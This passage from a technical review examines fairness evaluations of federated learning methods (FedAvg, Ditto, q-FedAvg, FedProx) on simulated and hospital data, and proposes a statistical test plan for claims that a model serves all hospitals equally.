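Dilley, Parra-Ullauri and colleagues (2024), in *Federated Fairness Analytics*, tested FedAvg, Ditto and q-FedAvg (a training algorithm for q-FFL) in 24 settings, each with 30 rounds and three repeats. Their fairness score averages four numbers between 0 and 1: how evenly accuracy matches each client's contribution to the model, how evenly rewards match that contribution, how equally the model treats a "sensitive" group, and mean accuracy.

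Neither Ditto nor q-FedAvg helped when the data were split randomly among clients. Ditto scored within 0.02 of FedAvg, while q-FedAvg ranged from 0.03 above it to 0.34 below. The table gives the scores on uneven data.

| Data | Split | FedAvg | q-FedAvg | Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 100 clients | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| CIFAR-10, 10 clients | Dirichlet, α = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
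| Network traffic, 100 clients | Dirichlet, α = 3 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| FEMNIST, 205 clients | By writer | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.67 |

Dilley and colleagues call the improvements marginal and limited to some non-IID settings. One gain, from 0.49 to 0.65, is fairly large, but both methods scored below FedAvg on the only natural split.

This is weaker evidence against the methods than it looks. The score penalises equal accuracy when clients contribute unequally, so it does not test Li and colleagues' claim for q-FFL. On FEMNIST, q was 0.0005, which makes the client weights almost identical to FedAvg's, so reweighting is unlikely to explain the lower score. Five writers trained in each of the 30 rounds, so at least 55 of the 205 writers never took part. The test used digits as the "sensitive" group, which illustrates the gap between simulations and real harms that Taik and colleagues describe.

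*FL-MedSegBench* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is a broader test on medical images divided by hospital, device or source. The table compares FedAvg with Ditto by Dice score in per cent.

| Task (clients) | Mean: FedAvg, Ditto | Spread: FedAvg, Ditto | Worst client: FedAvg, Ditto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps (5) | 74.4, 75.4 | 14.2, 5.6 | 49.7, 68.1 |
| Tissue slides (3) | 66.8, 69.2 | 4.8, 3.3 | 60.1, 64.6 |
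| Prostate (6) | 84.1, 82.2 | 4.8, 2.9 | 76.4, 77.8 |
| Breast ultrasound (4) | 80.6, 79.2 | 8.0, 6.6 | 71.9, 71.6 |
| Heart (5) | 82.4, 78.8 | 3.5, 3.0 | 79.0, 74.8 |
| Brain tumours (9) | 85.6, 82.2 | 4.1, 5.1 | 78.4, 76.0 |
| Retinal vessels (6) | 73.0, 65.8 | 3.3, 5.3 | 68.5, 55.8 |
| Pancreas (5) | 61.0, 45.9 | 15.1, 24.8 | 34.0, 14.6 |

Ditto narrowed the spread on five of the eight tasks but raised the worst client's score on only three. On the heart scans it narrowed the spread by levelling down, as both the mean and the worst score fell. The polyp result is the most impressive, but the worst client's 68.1% only comes close to the score that client got by training alone.

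Zhu and colleagues say that Ditto and FedRDN protect underperforming clients. But FedRDN, which uses data augmentation to reduce differences between clients, raised the worst client's score above FedAvg's on only two of the eight tasks. Some scores also rest on very few patients. Two of the prostate clients have 12 each, which leaves two or three for testing.

Results for Ditto in *Few-for-Many Personalized Federated Learning* (2026) suggest why simulated clients can be misleading. On two splits of CIFAR photographs that give each client only a few classes, the paper's values of Jain's index imply that Ditto cut the spread across clients from 14% to 5% of the mean and from 15% to 6%. On two medical datasets, the spread fell only from 24% to 23% (FedISIC skin images) and rose from 3% to 8% (Kvasir). The large reductions came where a personal model could benefit from learning which classes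 its client never sees.

Over five runs, Naseer and colleagues found that q-FedAvg had a slightly higher worst-client score than FedAvg (0.508 against 0.502), but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.436). q-FedAvg also had a larger gap between its best and worst clients (0.094 against 0.087). The only result significant at the 0.05 level was that FedProx, which keeps each client's model close to the shared one, lowered the worst client's score (p = 0.019). This would narrowly miss the threshold of 0.017 under a Bonferroni correction for the three methods they tested against FedAvg.

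*Federated Proximal Optimization for Privacy-Preserving Heart Disease Prediction* (2026) reports that the spread across four hospitals fell from 3.2 points with local-only training to 1.4 with FedProx. Because the baseline is local-only training, the gain may come from federation in general rather than from FedProx specifically. The hospitals have 98 to 242 patients each, and even if all of them had been used for testing, chance would typically produce a spread of about 2.5 points.

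None of these comparisons includes GIFAIR-FL, so its large leads on handwriting and Shakespeare remain without a test on hospital data.

### Using natural and simulated clients together

*From Data Heterogeneity to Convergence* recommends a natural split as the main test and a Dirichlet split as an additional controlled test. A Dirichlet split with a fixed α varies the label proportions but models client sizes and dropouts poorly, so training is often faster and smoother than it would be in a real deployment. The review also recommends reporting α, the random seeds, the classes each client holds, a histogram of client sizes and numerical measures of how much the clients differ. It focuses on the speed and stability of training, but the results for Ditto give a similar reason to put natural splits first in fairness tests.

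If an organisation has a central dataset without client labels, it can use the method in *Improved Modelling of Federated Datasets using Mixtures-of-Dirichlet-Multinomials* (Scott and Cahill, 2024) to make simulated clients resemble its real ones.

1. Each real client counts its examples of every label.
2. The server assumes there are a few types of client, each with its own Dirichlet parameters and its own distribution of client sizes. It estimates these from sums over many clients, so it never needs to see one client's counts.
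3. To create a simulated client, the server draws a type, then a size and a set of label proportions, and fills the client with matching examples from the central dataset.

On FEMNIST, Scott and Cahill trained FedAvg with various settings on the real writers and on simulated ones. Final accuracy differed from that on the real writers by 1.6 points on average with the fitted clients and by 3.3 points with clients that received random images. Clients with the exact label counts of real writers but randomly chosen images behaved much like the fitted clients, so the remaining difference must come from something other than labels, most likely handwriting.

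Scott and Cahill compared overall accuracy, not the spread in accuracy across clients. Fitted clients will probably understate that spread, because the same letter looks alike on all of them. Scott and Cahill also used public datasets, so their method still needs to be tested on a live deployment.

The exact-label control is also useful for fairness. An evaluator with access to the pooled records can measure the spread under three splits: records assigned at random to clients of the real sizes, records assigned at random but matching each client's real label counts, and the real clients' own records. An increase from the first to the second suggests that label mix contributes to the spread, and an increase from the second to the third suggests that other differences do, such as scanners or patients.

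### A plan for testing "this model serves all hospitals equally"

Suppose six hospitals train a model to detect a disease and expect about 85% accuracy.

1. **Claim.** The hospitals agree before training that "equally" means that accuracy on new patients differs by less than 10 points between any two of them. They also require that no hospital would do clearly better with a model trained on its own records.
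2. **Split.** Each hospital is one client, however small. All records of a patient go either into training or into testing, and the test patients are the most recent ones. If the claim covers hospitals that join later, the evaluator also trains six more models, each without one hospital, and tests each model on the hospital left out.
3. **Controls.** The comparison includes FedAvg, FedAvg with equal client weights, local-only models and fine-tuned FedAvg, all with the same tuning effort. The three-way comparison of spreads helps to explain any gap.
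4. **Metrics.** The report gives every hospital's accuracy, the worst hospital's accuracy and the spread corrected for sampling noise. It also gives the share of hospitals that do better than with both local training and FedAvg, a measure used in *PLayer-FL* (2025).
5. **Test patients.** Six hospitals form 15 pairs, and the claim needs the 90% interval for the difference to lie within ±10 points for all of them. If the hospitals are truly equal, about 400 test patients at each give an 80% chance of this. A margin of 5 points would take about 1,600.

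Accuracy can hide missed cases when a disease is rare. If the claim is about the share of sick patients the model detects, the 400 must all be sick. At a hospital where 5% of patients have the disease, that means testing 8,000 patients.

One pair with a clearly larger gap would refute the claim. Because the evaluator looks at 15 pairs, the interval for refutation should be wider, at 99.7%. With 400 test patients each, accuracies of 89% and 70% would refute the claim, since the interval for the difference runs from about 11 to 27 points. Accuracies of 88% and 79% would neither confirm nor refute it, because the 90% interval runs from about 5 to 13 points. A hospital whose own model clearly beats the shared one on the same test patients would also refute the claim.

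The heart-disease hospitals could not pass this test however good the model was. With 16 Swiss test patients, the 90% interval for the difference between Switzerland and Cleveland extends about 21 points either way. Rotating the test set to test every patient once would narrow it to about 12 points, still wider than the margin.
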